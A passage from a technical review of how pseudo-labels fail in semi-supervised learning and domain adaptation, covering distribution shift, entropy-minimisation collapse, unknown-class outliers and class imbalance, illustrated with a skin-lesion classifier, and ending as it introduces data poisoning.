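| 2σ | 50.0% | under 0.01% | 25.0% |
| 3σ | 84.1% | under 0.01% | 42.1% |

After a shift of σ, the best boundary also lies σ further along the scale. About 8 per cent of lesions fall between the old boundary and the new one. The classifier labels all of them malignant, but 86 per cent are benign, rising to 98 per cent right beside the old boundary. This strip accounts for 6.8 of the 8.0 percentage points of error. Elsewhere the classifier's error rate is only 1.3 per cent.

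The classifier also makes some of these mistakes with high confidence. If its probabilities were accurate for close-ups, it gives a lesion in the middle of the strip a 0.88 probability of being malignant, although 88 per cent of such lesions are benign. A confidence threshold of 0.95 would reduce the share of wrong pseudo-labels from 8.0 to about 2.5 per cent. But it would exclude far more benign lesions than malignant ones, and 63 per cent of the accepted pseudo-labels would be "malignant", although only half the lesions are.

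Label noise of this kind is unbounded. Yi and colleagues prove that for any small δ there is a region where the source model's label is wrong with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the shift, as a fraction of the distance between the means, exceeds ln((1 − δ)/δ)/d, where d is the number of features. With 2,048 features and δ = 0.01, a shift of about 0.2 per cent of that distance is enough. The theorem doesn't establish how many inputs fall in the region, and after such a small shift there may be hardly any, but their share grows with the shift.

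Real images show the same clustering. Yi and colleagues applied a source model to VisDA, a benchmark for adapting models from computer-generated images of 12 kinds of object to real ones. In every class, a large proportion of an image's nearest neighbours had pseudo-labels that differed from the image's true label, and the model gave some of these pseudo-labels a probability above 0.75. Many adaptation methods correct an image's pseudo-label using those of its neighbours, which fails when most of the neighbours' labels are wrong too.

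### A bound with an unknown term

When can a model trained on one domain be expected to work on another? The standard answer is a bound that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to two-class problems and to every classifier h in a chosen set, such as all those that use a single cut-off:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½D + C + λ.

- ε_T(h) is the error on the target, the quantity of interest.
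- ε_S(h) is the error on the source, which engineers can estimate from source labels.
- D is the divergence between the domains. For any two classifiers in the set, compare how often they disagree on source inputs and on target inputs. D is twice the largest such difference.
- C allows for estimating D from a finite sample. It shrinks as the sample grows.
- λ is the sum of the source and target errors of the classifier h* for which this sum is lowest.

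The proof compares h with h*. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement on the target exceeds their disagreement on the source by at most ½D, and they can disagree on the source only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

For the clinic's shift of σ, with unlimited data, the source error is 2.3 per cent and ½D is 19.2 per cent. The best single cut-off for both domains lies halfway between the old and new boundaries. It misclassifies about 3.65 per cent of lesions in each domain, so λ, the sum of the two errors, is 7.3 per cent. The resulting bound of 28.7 per cent is correct but too loose to predict the actual error, which is 8.0 per cent.

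Engineers can approximate D using only unlabelled inputs, by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. But λ includes an error on the target, so calculating it requires target labels. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls this term "nonestimable". In practice, engineers assume it is small.

Reducing the measurable terms can make λ larger. A popular family of methods trains a network to transform the inputs so that source and target look alike and the source error stays low. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which this fails completely. Source inputs are numbers from −1 to 0, and those above −½ belong to class 1. Target inputs are numbers from 1 to 2, and those below 1½ belong to class 1. A single rule, "class 1 between −½ and 1½", classifies both domains perfectly.

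Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input spreads both domains evenly over the numbers from 0 to 1, so the divergence is zero. But class 1 is now the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target, so any label a classifier gives a number is right in one domain and wrong in the other. The two error rates therefore always sum to 1, and a classifier with no errors on the source gets every target label wrong. The transformation has raised λ from 0 to 1, and this increase cannot be detected from unlabelled data.

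### Noise-tolerant training after a shift

Noise-tolerant losses are meant for bounded noise, but in the clinic's strip wrong labels outnumber correct ones by about six to one, so a network gets the lowest loss by repeating the wrong ones. Yi and colleagues prove a general version of this for several such losses. In the region where pseudo-labels are wrong with probability 1 − δ, the classifier that minimises the loss on the noisy labels disagrees with the one that minimises it on correct labels with probability at least 1 − δ.

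Early learning still helps. Yi and colleagues analyse a linear classifier trained on two clusters, where every input too close to the boundary has the wrong label. If no more than half the labels are wrong and the clusters are tight enough, then at some point early in training the classifier assigns many mislabelled inputs to their correct class. This is probably because inputs far from the boundary, which have correct labels, dominate the first updates.

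The guarantee is weak unless the clusters are very tight. If the spread of each cluster is a tenth of the distance from its centre to the boundary and 16 per cent of the labels are wrong, the formula guarantees only 4.5 per cent accuracy on the mislabelled inputs. If the spread is a fiftieth of that distance, it guarantees 75 per cent. The theorem also assumes equal numbers of wrong labels in both classes, whereas a simple shift puts nearly all of them in one.

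The experiments support the result more strongly than the theorem does. Target accuracy rose above the accuracy of the pseudo-labels during the first few training steps, then fell back as the networks memorised the errors. This happened much faster than with ordinary label noise. Early-learning regularisation, which holds a network to its earlier predictions, prevented the fall, but generalised cross-entropy did not. The table gives accuracy in per cent on VisDA, averaged over classes, and on DomainNet, which contains photographs, clip art, paintings and sketches. SHOT, G-SFDA and NRC are source-free methods that refine pseudo-labels using class centres or neighbours.

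| Method | VisDA | VisDA, regularised | DomainNet | DomainNet, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 46.6 | 74.6 | 61.0 | 73.8 |
| SHOT | 82.9 | 84.1 | 77.7 | 79.7 |
| G-SFDA | 84.8 | 86.4 | 72.8 | 74.6 |
| NRC | 85.4 | 85.8 | 76.4 | 79.4 |

The first row overstates the effect of the regulariser because it compares an unadapted model with one that also trained on target pseudo-labels. The other rows isolate its effect and show gains of 0.4 to 3.0 points in average accuracy. On VisDA, however, regularisation lowered accuracy on trucks in all four cases, for example from 58.2 to 48.2 per cent with SHOT. The source model recognised only 8.0 per cent of trucks, so its early predictions for that class were probably not worth preserving.

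Generalised cross-entropy and two similar noise-tolerant losses improved on ordinary cross-entropy but gave only marginal gains when combined with SHOT or NRC. Yi and colleagues suggest that real pseudo-labels contain both bounded and unbounded noise, and that these losses deal only with the bounded part.

Later work showed that a method designed for bounded noise can still help. In *De-Confusing Pseudo-Labels in Source-Free Domain Adaptation*, Diamant, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2024) learn a transition matrix for the pseudo-labels, using the similarity between classes as a first guess at which classes the labeller confuses. Adding the matrix to three source-free methods, including SHOT, improved their accuracy. The matrix depends on the assumption that each class's correct label remains its most common pseudo-label. This holds after the clinic's shift of σ, but not after a shift of 2σ. With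 the smaller shift, 84 per cent of benign lesions keep the right label, even though nearly all those beside the old boundary have the wrong one. Diamant and colleagues also drew their pseudo-labels partly from a large pretrained network, which depends less on the source data.

Another remedy is to keep only the mean and spread of each source class, which take little storage and reveal no individual photographs. Su, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training*, used these statistics to match clusters in the target data to the source classes. They found that self-training alone was prone to confirmation bias when the shift was large, and gave much worse results than this matching. Combining the two worked better than either alone.

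### Moving in small steps

Domains often change gradually, for example as a camera's sensor ages. Suppose the clinic's lesions eventually look 4σ darker. Benign lesions then look as dark as malignant ones used to, and the original classifier mislabels 97.7 per cent of them. Self-training on these pseudo-labels can't recover the right boundary. But if the clinic has unlabelled photographs from each stage of the change, it can adapt in four steps of 1σ each. After the first step, 92 per cent of the pseudo-labels are correct. If self-training then moves the boundary back to midway between the two classes, the error returns to 2.3 per cent before the next step.

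Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, prove that the method can work this well when each class follows a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction, the first classifier is nearly optimal and unlabelled data are unlimited. They also tested it on school portraits taken between 1905 and 1973, which a network had to sort by gender. After training on 2,000 labelled portraits from before 1935, the network correctly sorted 98 per cent of other portraits from those years but only 75 per cent of the most recent ones. Self-training directly on the recent portraits raised accuracy on them to 77 per cent, while self-training on 14,000 unlabelled portraits in date order raised it to 84 per cent.

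For more general data, the guarantee is weaker. It uses the ramp loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction, 0 for a correct one that is far enough from the boundary, and somewhere between for a correct one that is closer. Let ρ be the furthest that any input has to move in one step, and let m be the margin, the distance from the boundary that the classifier tries to keep. If ρ is less than m, and the class proportions stay the same, then

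new loss ≤ [2/(1 − ρ/m)] · old loss + α* + sampling error,

where α* is the lowest loss that any classifier in the set can achieve on the new domain. If each step covers half the margin, the first factor is 4, so the limit can quadruple at every step.

Kumar and colleagues show that exponential growth is sometimes unavoidable for this method. For a starting loss α0 of up to a quarter, they construct a series of 2T small shifts after which the loss is at least min(0.5, ½ · 2^T · α0), even with unlimited unlabelled data. If α0 is 1 per cent and T is 6, the loss reaches at least 32 per cent after 12 shifts. The error rate may be lower, because the ramp loss also penalises correct predictions near the boundary. When a perfect classifier exists at every stage and the first model has no loss, the error stays at zero, so the growth comes from small initial mistakes that carry over from one round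 to the next.

The method also depends on regularising the new model in each round, for example by limiting the size of its weights. Otherwise, a linear classifier can fit its pseudo-labels ever more closely by scaling up its weights, without moving its boundary. Removing regularisation lowered accuracy from 84 to 77 per cent on the portraits and from 88 to 46 per cent on gradually rotated digits. More unlabelled data did not narrow the gap.

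Gradual self-training also needs a single pseudo-label for each input rather than probabilities. A model's current predictions already minimize cross-entropy against its own probabilities, so training on those probabilities doesn't change the model. Ambiguous inputs do need probabilities, so a clinic with both a changing camera and many borderline lesions can't use one labeling rule for both problems.

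Small steps help only if individual inputs change little at each step. If the clinic phases out its special camera by sending a few more phone pictures each month, the mixture changes gradually, but each phone picture differs from a close-up as much as it would after a sudden switch. Kumar and colleagues found no benefit from gradual self-training in an experiment of this kind.

### Entropy minimisation and collapse

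Test-time adaptation must handle inputs in whatever order they arrive. Tent adapts a network by lowering the entropy of each prediction. It updates once per batch and changes only the scale and offset parameters in the normalisation layers, which keep internal signals within a stable range. This often restores accuracy when a mild shift has made the network's predictions less certain without moving many images across class boundaries.

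As with a majority-vote reward, giving every input the same answer is optimal because it can reduce the entropy to zero. A network can drift towards this state because it uses the same parameters for every image. An update that makes it more confident that one image is benign also pushes its predictions for similar images, including malignant ones near the decision boundary, towards "benign".

Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) found in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* that the tendency to favour one class begins before adaptation. They adapted one network to ImageNet photographs with artificial fog and another to images of breast tissue from a new hospital, then measured how often each predicted certain classes.

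| New domain and class | True share | Predicted before adapting | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4, normal tissue | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 5, normal tissue | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Heavy fog, geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

Foggy scenes probably look like the steam around a geyser. Nielen and colleagues say entropy minimisation amplifies the initial bias, but at hospital 4 it reduced a moderate bias. The outcome seems to depend on how much the classes have already merged. While most tumour images are still on the correct side of the boundary, more confident predictions can separate the two groups. Once most of them have crossed it, the same updates move the rest across too.

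*CAMA* (Kang and Guo, 2026) describes the end of the process mathematically. Suppose a network ranks the same class first for every image in a batch, and let L be the average entropy of its predictions. The average probability of that class is then at least e^(−L), which is 61 per cent when L is 0.5, 90 per cent when it is 0.1 and 99 per cent when it is 0.01. This holds because the entropy of a prediction is never less than the negative logarithm of its highest probability. Reducing the entropy to zero therefore raises the probability of that class to 1 for every image in the batch.

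They also prove that a network will predict the same class for every image if the images' internal features are similar enough. Their experiments used CLIP and related models, which choose the class whose written description best matches the image. Artificial noise made CLIP's features more alike, raising their average cosine similarity from 0.79 to 0.92, where 1 means identical. But the features were still not similar enough for the proof to apply, since CLIP classified 44.7 per cent of noisy CIFAR-10 images correctly before adaptation, and a model that predicted the same one of the ten classes every time would get 10 per cent right. The theorems explain why a collapsing model doesn't recover, but not how the collapse starts.

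### Mixed shifts, small batches and ordered classes

Early tests of these methods used large, shuffled batches with one kind of shift at a time. In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested less convenient streams, using ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of severe artificial damage, such as noise, blur and fog.

One source of trouble was batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales each image using the average and spread of the whole batch. These figures are unreliable if the batch mixes several kinds of damage, contains a single image or consists mostly of one class. Tent reduced the average accuracy of a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation from 18.0 to 0.1 per cent when images arrived one at a time, and to 2.1 per cent when they arrived class by class. Layers that normalise each image separately were more stable, but they did not always prevent collapse. The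 table gives accuracy in per cent for two networks with layers of this second kind, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT). SAR and SAR² are Niu and colleagues' own methods.

| Test stream | Network | No adaptation | Tent | SAR | SAR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 kinds mixed | ResNet-50 | 30.6 | 13.4 | 38.3 | 43.3 |
| All 15 kinds mixed | ViT | 29.9 | 16.5 | 57.1 | 61.2 |
| One image at a time | ResNet-50 | 30.6 | 21.5 | 34.5 | 53.8 |
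| One image at a time | ViT | 29.9 | 47.7 | 56.3 | 67.4 |
| Class by class | ResNet-50 | 30.6 | 22.0 | 37.2 | 51.7 |
| Class by class | ViT | 29.9 | 47.3 | 58.0 | 64.6 |

Tent derailed the ResNet-50 on all three streams and the ViT on the mixed stream. These averages combine large gains with collapses. On the class-by-class stream, for example, Tent raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on pixelated images from 28.4 to 49.4 per cent but lowered its accuracy on foggy images from 33.6 to 1.8 per cent.

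Niu and colleagues recorded the size of the gradient, which determines how far each update moves the parameters, to find out what precedes a collapse. Under severe noise, the ResNet-50's gradients grew sharply as it began to put every image in one class, then fell almost to zero. Under moderate noise, they remained stable and the network did not collapse. A few images with very large gradients therefore seem to trigger the collapse, and once every prediction is certain, no gradient remains to reverse it.

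Discarding images with large gradients would be the obvious remedy, but the normal size of a gradient differs between networks and types of damage. SAR uses entropy instead, which has a fixed range, and handles each batch as follows:

1. It ignores images whose predictions have more than 40 per cent of the maximum entropy, since these include many of those with large gradients.
2. For the remaining images, it finds a small change to the parameters that would raise the entropy most.
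3. It calculates the gradient at those altered parameters and applies it to the original ones. This favours regions where small disturbances hardly change the loss.
4. If the running average of the entropy falls below a very low limit, it restores the original parameters, because a collapsed network is abnormally confident.

The first step can't remove confident mistakes, such as foggy scenes classified as geysers with high confidence. SAR² therefore also monitors the network's internal features. It keeps an average feature vector for each predicted class, averages these vectors, and runs the result through the network's classifier. An unbiased network should give every class equal probability at this central point, so SAR² penalises any preference for one class. It also penalises strong correlations between features. Both measures were higher from the start under severe noise, and the preference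 for one class grew quickly before the collapse.

The extra penalties matter most over long runs. When the ResNet-50 processed the 15 kinds of damage in succession, class by class and without a reset, SAR averaged 27.4 per cent accuracy, lower than the unadapted network, and SAR² averaged 49.3 per cent. SAR² takes 226 seconds to process 50,000 images, about twice as long as Tent, which takes 110.

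### Keeping every class in use

Nielen and colleagues counter the bias directly by dividing each image's entropy by the share of recent images that the network put in the same class. With 1,000 classes, if the network labels a quarter of all images "geyser", a foggy image with that label counts about 1/250 as much as an image from a class with an average share. On the tissue images, Tent's accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, for a substantial fraction of hospital pairs, although its average of 87.9 per cent was slightly above the unadapted ResNet's 87.4. With the new weights, the average was 96.5 per cent and no pair collapsed. Nielen and colleagues measured accuracy on images that they had kept out of the adaptation, because a running average over the stream can stay high even when accuracy collapses near the end.

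CAMA, Kang and Guo's method, adds a second term to the entropy loss:

loss = average entropy + λ · KL(p̄ ‖ π).

Here λ is the weight of the new term, unrelated to the λ in the error bound, and p̄ is the network's average prediction over a batch. π is an estimate of how common each class is, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p̄ and π. The network can become more certain about individual images, but the new term penalizes it if too many of them end up in one class.

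CAMA estimates π from the first few batches, before any updates. It uses class rankings because averaging the predicted probabilities would build the existing bias into the reference. For each image, the first-ranked class gets a weight of 1, the second ½, the third ⅓ and so on, so a class ranked first with a probability of 0.99 counts the same as one ranked first with 0.6. CAMA then averages the weights over the images and moves the result somewhat towards equal shares.

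Kang and Guo prove that this loss prevents complete collapse even when the network gives the same prediction for every image. With entropy alone, every optimum puts all the probability in one class. With λ above 1, the only optimum gives each class a probability proportional to π^(λ/(λ − 1)). If π is 0.7 and 0.3 and λ is 2, the optimum is about 0.84 and 0.16, so the rarer class keeps some probability, but less than its reference share of 0.3.

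In tests of seven models on three sets of damaged images, CAMA was the most accurate method in 20 of the 21 combinations. BATCLIP and Mint were the strongest earlier methods in these tests. The table gives CLIP's accuracy in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, noise only | CIFAR-10, all damage | ImageNet, all damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 44.7 | 61.2 | 24.5 |
| Tent | 24.0 | 62.0 | 25.2 |
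| BATCLIP | 63.7 | 73.9 | 30.7 |
| Mint | 64.9 | 73.7 | 32.4 |
| CAMA | 71.3 | 79.5 | 34.9 |

Tent nearly halved CLIP's accuracy on noisy images, although its average result again looks harmless. It collapsed this way on six of the seven models. CAMA's performance depended heavily on the choice of reference, π. Its CIFAR-10 score was 79.6 per cent with the true class proportions and almost the same with the ranking estimate, but 68.0 with the model's average probabilities. Removing the part of the loss that rewards confident predictions lowered the score to 65.4, so preventing collapse was not enough by itself.

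CAMA relies on each batch having roughly the same class proportions as the whole stream. When images arrive class by class, it needs a stored sample of earlier images to keep the batches balanced. Lin, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* that images from classes the network has never seen also disrupt entropy minimisation, because the method makes the network more certain of labels that cannot be right. The guarantee concerns only how often the network uses each class. If the network swapped the labels of benign and malignant lesions in a balanced set, neither term of the loss would change.

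## Unlabelled data from unknown classes or in other proportions

Pseudo-labels can go wrong even when each kind of lesion, benign or malignant, looks the same in the unlabelled photographs as in the labelled ones. The unlabelled set may include unknown classes, such as insect bites and tattoos, for which the clinic's list has no correct label. Alternatively, it may contain only known classes, but in different proportions from the labelled set. The list then has a correct label for every photograph, but the classifier favours the wrong class in doubtful cases.

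### A confident label for an insect bite

A classifier gives each label on its list a score and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. With two labels, the probability of "benign" is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the benign score minus the malignant score.

Suppose an ordinary mole scores 9 for benign and 4 for malignant. The gap between the scores, d, is 5, which gives "benign" a probability of 0.993. An insect bite resembles neither class and scores only 1 and −3, but "benign" still gets a probability of 0.982, because the probability depends only on d, which is 4. The bite therefore passes a confidence threshold of 0.95 and enters the training set as a benign lesion.

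### The case against unknown classes

Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) ran an early test of this damage in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*. They kept 400 labels for each of the six animal classes in CIFAR-10 and took the unlabelled images from four classes, some of them animals and some not. As they replaced animal classes in the unlabelled data with others, such as ships, using that data could make a network perform worse than training on the labels alone. They had not retuned the methods for these conditions and noted that doing so might narrow the gap.

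Later "safe" methods try to detect images from unknown classes and remove them or give them less weight. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) describes detecting and filtering as a major trend.

*Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2025) identifies a flaw in the evidence for these methods, which is that earlier tests kept the unlabelled set at a fixed size. In a set of 10,000 images, raising the unknown share from 20 to 60 per cent replaces 4,000 useful images with unknown-class ones, and either the loss or the addition could lower accuracy.

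The objection mainly weakens the evidence that accuracy falls as the share of unknown-class images rises, because removing useful images can explain that fall. Their removal doesn't easily explain why a network ends up less accurate than the labelled-only baseline, which uses no unlabelled images.

### Keeping the useful images

He and colleagues kept the known-class images fixed while adding more and more unknown-class ones. Their main test used five CIFAR-10 classes as known, with 100 labelled images in total, and the other five as unknown. They ran ten standard methods and five safe ones three times each. The table shows the percentage accuracy of some of these methods. ICT trains on blends of images, and the last three methods are safe ones.

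| Method | No unknown-class images | Half of them added | All added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 61.7 | 61.7 | 61.7 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 67.7 | 66.0 | 65.4 |
| ICT | 61.8 | 62.0 | 62.1 |
| FixMatch | 61.2 | 51.4 | 36.5 |
| FlexMatch | 77.0 | 70.4 | 63.8 |
| FreeMatch | 76.0 | 63.5 | 44.0 |
| OpenMatch | 71.3 | 59.5 | 47.3 |
| MTCF | 77.2 | 72.3 | 69.2 |
| UASD | 61.8 | 61.6 | 61.8 |

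Unknown classes usually did harm in experiments by He and colleagues, who nevertheless conclude that such harm is not inevitable. With the useful images held fixed, adding all the unknown-class images lowered the accuracy of 13 of the 15 methods and left six below the labelled-only baseline. Most methods still gained something from the unlabelled set as a whole.

ICT and UASD count as robust in this study because their accuracy hardly changed, but they gained almost nothing from the useful images. A method that ignored unlabelled data would look just as robust by this measure.

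The number of unknown-class images mattered most, but so did their content to a lesser degree. FixMatch scored 61.2 per cent with neither frog nor truck images added, 50.4 per cent when frogs were the only unknown class added, and 71.0 per cent when trucks were.

FixMatch's low starting score suggests that the size of these effects depends on the set-up. *IOMatch* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2023) reported 81.6 per cent for FixMatch on the six animal classes, with 24 labels and with unknown classes present. It used a different network and gave the best result from any point in training, which hides later declines. In a similar test with 30 labels, *Geometric Gradient Rectification for Safe Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reported 83.7 per cent for FixMatch and 26.7 per cent for training on the labelled images alone. When labels are this scarce, unlabelled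 images can help a great deal even if some belong to unknown classes.

### Near and far outliers

Outliers, here images from unknown classes, may be near (resembling the known classes) or far (having nothing in common with them). In *C-Score*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds. They kept all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images in the unlabelled pool, used 40 labels, and added enough outliers to make up between 10 and 50 per cent of the pool. CIFAR-100 was one source of near outliers. The far outliers included handwritten digits, random noise and photographs of house numbers.

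The study also measured how unevenly a network spreads its predictions across classes. Its concentration index is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's average prediction on unlabelled images and an equal share for every class. The index is 0 if the average prediction is spread equally over all ten classes and 2.30 if it falls entirely in one. The table compares a clean pool with pools that were half outliers. DS3L is a safe method that gives suspicious images less weight.

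| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, house numbers | Index, clean | Index, CIFAR-100 | Index, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 71.3% | 62.5% | 70.5% | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| FlexMatch | 79.2% | 64.3% | 69.4% | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| SoftMatch | 72.7% | 60.0% | 68.8% | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| DS3L | 72.5% | 61.6% | 70.2% | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.61 |

Near outliers lowered accuracy the most. Images of house numbers hardly changed FixMatch's accuracy but nearly quadrupled its concentration index. Chen, Fu and colleagues call this "accuracy masking" and interpret it as hidden damage to the learning process.

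The index alone is weak evidence of such damage, because it includes the outliers. Suppose a network spreads the known-class images evenly over ten classes but puts every house number in one of them. If half the pool consists of house numbers, that class gets 55 per cent of the predictions and each of the others gets 5 per cent. The index is then 0.63, although the network has no bias on the known-class images.

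Even with a fixed pool, a larger share of outliers can also leave fewer known-class images in each training step. Each step used 448 unlabelled images, regardless of pool size. If the program drew them at random, only about 224 came from known classes when half the pool was outliers. This may explain part of the fall in accuracy, but not why CIFAR-100 images did more harm than the same number of house-number images.

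Accuracy was sometimes higher when the unlabelled pool contained a small share of far outliers. FixMatch scored 76.5 per cent when a fifth of the pool was random noise and 71.3 per cent when the pool was clean. But scores typically varied by more than four points between runs, so this difference may be due to chance.

He and colleagues had found the opposite for most methods, which did worse with handwritten digits than with other CIFAR-10 classes. FixMatch was an exception. The two studies used different numbers of labels, known classes and outliers, so they don't settle which kind of outlier is worse. In their 2024 survey, Guo and colleagues list when mismatched data help or harm as an unsolved theoretical problem.

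### The cost of rejecting outliers

OpenMatch filters images with a separate yes-or-no detector for each known class. It finds an image's most likely class and keeps the image only if that class's detector gives it a probability of at least 0.5. If the insect bite's most likely class is "benign" but the "benign" detector gives it only 0.1, OpenMatch excludes the image.

The detectors learn from the same few labels as the classifier. With four labels per class on the animal images, Li, Qi and colleagues measured accuracies of 43.6 per cent for OpenMatch, 39.1 for DS3L and 35.3 for UASD, far below FixMatch's 81.6. They conclude that "a bad detector is worse than no detector at all". A bad detector rejects many images from known classes, and the network can't easily correct the mistake because it no longer trains on them.

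OpenMatch trails FixMatch by less when more labels are available. In Chen, Shao and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-30, a set of larger photographs, OpenMatch scored 58.6 per cent and FixMatch 73.9 per cent when 1 per cent of the known-class images had labels. With 5 per cent labelled, they scored 86.7 and 88.8 per cent.

*Diversify and Conquer* trains several prediction functions and treats images on which they disagree as likely outliers. IOMatch, by Li, Qi and colleagues, keeps doubtful images in training by adding one extra class for everything unknown. It multiplies the classifier's probability for each known class by the probability from that class's detector, then assigns the remaining probability to the unknown class. If the classifier gives the insect bite 0.98 for benign and 0.02 for malignant, and the two detectors give 0.1 and 0.2, the training target is 0.098 benign, 0.004 malignant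 and 0.898 unknown.

IOMatch scored 89.7 per cent in the test with four labels per class. Its advantage was largest when labels were scarce and outliers were common. With 80 known classes, 20 unknown ones and 25 labels per class, it scored 64.8 per cent, slightly less than the 65.7 per cent of the best standard method. The extra class can also do harm, since training on a rare cancer with the target "unknown" pushes the classifier away from the correct label.

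### Checking updates against trusted labels

Another approach is to judge unlabelled images by how training on them affects the network's fit to the trusted labels. He and colleagues describe DS3L as a two-level version in which one level trains the network on weighted images and the other adjusts the weights.

Chen, Shao and colleagues compared the directions of gradients. Gradients from outliers were mostly at right angles to those from correct labels, so they added noise without systematically undoing what the network had learned. Difficult known-class images with wrong pseudo-labels more often produced gradients directly opposed to those from correct labels. A filter that removes only outliers would leave these more harmful images in the training data.

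Their remedy changes the update without rejecting any image. Let g_s be the gradient from the labelled images and g_u the gradient from the unlabelled ones. If their dot product is negative, the program replaces g_u with

g_u − [(g_u · g_s)/‖g_s‖²] · g_s.

For example, if g_s is (1, 0) and g_u is (−2, 3), their dot product is −2 and the corrected gradient is (0, 3). The correction removes only the part of g_u that opposes the labels. It added about 11 per cent to training time.

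The gains were small. With five labels per class, IOMatch improved from 89.9 to 91.9 per cent and OpenMatch only from 47.3 to 47.4, since correcting gradients can't restore images that a filter has discarded. The protection also applies only to the current step and depends on a gradient from very few labels, so if those labels include the doctors' mistake about nails, the correction protects that mistake.

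### How a rare class shrinks

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 unlabelled lesions are malignant. Darkness again follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in each class, but the means are only 2σ apart. The first classifier uses these distributions and the true class proportions to give each lesion its more probable label. Each later classifier uses the same distributions but takes the class proportions from the previous round's pseudo-labels.

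| Round | Lesions labelled malignant | Of these, truly malignant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 622 | 461 |
| 2 | 444 | 361 |
| 3 | 347 | 296 |
| 4 | 289 | 254 |

The first classifier assigns most doubtful lesions to the more common class, so it labels only 6.2 per cent of lesions malignant. The second classifier uses that figure as the true proportion and requires stronger evidence before labelling a lesion malignant. After many rounds, the number of cancers found levels off at about 115. The share of "malignant" labels that are correct rises from 74 per cent to about 95 per cent, so checking only those labels would make the results look better than they are.

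Real networks show the same pattern. *CReST* (Wei, Sohn and colleagues, 2021) trained FixMatch on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. The network recognised 98.5 per cent of test images from the most common class but only 8.4 per cent from the rarest. When it predicted the rarest class, it was right 97.7 per cent of the time. The labelled and unlabelled images had the same class proportions, so a network can miss most images from a rare class even when the two sets match.

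### Restoring the proportions

CReST uses the high precision of rare-class pseudo-labels. After each round, it adds all the images labelled as the rarest class to the training set, but only a fraction of those labelled as common classes. With 100-to-1 class imbalance and a typical square-root setting of the rule, it would add 10 per cent of the images labelled as the most common class.

An extended version of CReST adds distribution alignment, which multiplies each predicted probability by the class's share of the labelled set, divides it by the class's average predicted probability, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If 10 per cent of labelled lesions are malignant but the classifier's predicted probability of malignancy averages 4 per cent, a prediction of 0.2 rises to 0.4. With a 200-to-1 class imbalance and 10 per cent of images labelled, FixMatch scored 59.7 per cent on a balanced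 test set, CReST 64.1 and the extended version 67.7.

Alignment can do harm when the labelled and unlabelled sets have different class proportions. Suppose 10 per cent of the labelled lesions are malignant but only 1 per cent of the unlabelled ones are, and the classifier's average prediction correctly matches that 1 per cent. Aligning it with the labelled set would raise a lesion's predicted probability of malignancy from 0.2 to 0.73 and create false alarms. *Leveraging Label Proportion Prior for Class-Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) adds a loss that keeps average predictions close to known class proportions, so it also depends on those proportions being right.

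Adaptive thresholds, which can admit more images from neglected classes, did not reliably protect against images from unknown classes. When He and colleagues added all the unknown-class images, FixMatch, which uses a fixed threshold, lost 25 points. Of the two methods with adaptive thresholds, FlexMatch lost 13 points and FreeMatch lost 32.

Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, studied changed proportions in domain adaptation. They tested 13 methods on 560 pairs of source and target data, including photographs, text and medical records. Under severe changes in proportions, the methods often did worse than the unadapted source model. Two additions helped:

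1. During training, the program samples the labelled classes equally and uses current pseudo-labels to balance the target data as well.
2. After training, it estimates the target proportions, multiplies each class's probability by its estimated share and rescales the results.

Together they often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points when proportions had changed a lot, and otherwise changed it by less than half a point.

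The second step depends on a good estimate of the class proportions. *Sampling Control for Imbalanced Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) makes the same point about methods that use estimated proportions to adjust pseudo-labels. If each class looks the same in both sets, labelled validation images can help provide that estimate. Suppose the clinic's classifier labels as malignant 90 per cent of the malignant validation lesions and 10 per cent of the benign ones. If it labels 18 per cent of the new photographs malignant, the true malignant share π satisfies 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.18, so π is 10 per cent.

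Unknown classes distort this calculation. If a fifth of the new photographs showed insect bites and the classifier labelled them all benign, the share labelled malignant would fall to 14.4 per cent and the estimate to 5.5 per cent, although 10 per cent of the actual lesions would still be malignant. Reweighting the classifier with that estimate would make it miss more cancers.

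## Data altered on purpose

Insect bites get into the clinic's unlabelled photographs by accident, but someone may also tamper with the collection to change what the classifier learns. Poisoning means selecting, adding or altering training data to serve a goal. Because the person chooses the data for its effect, the share of bad data is a poor guide to the harm.

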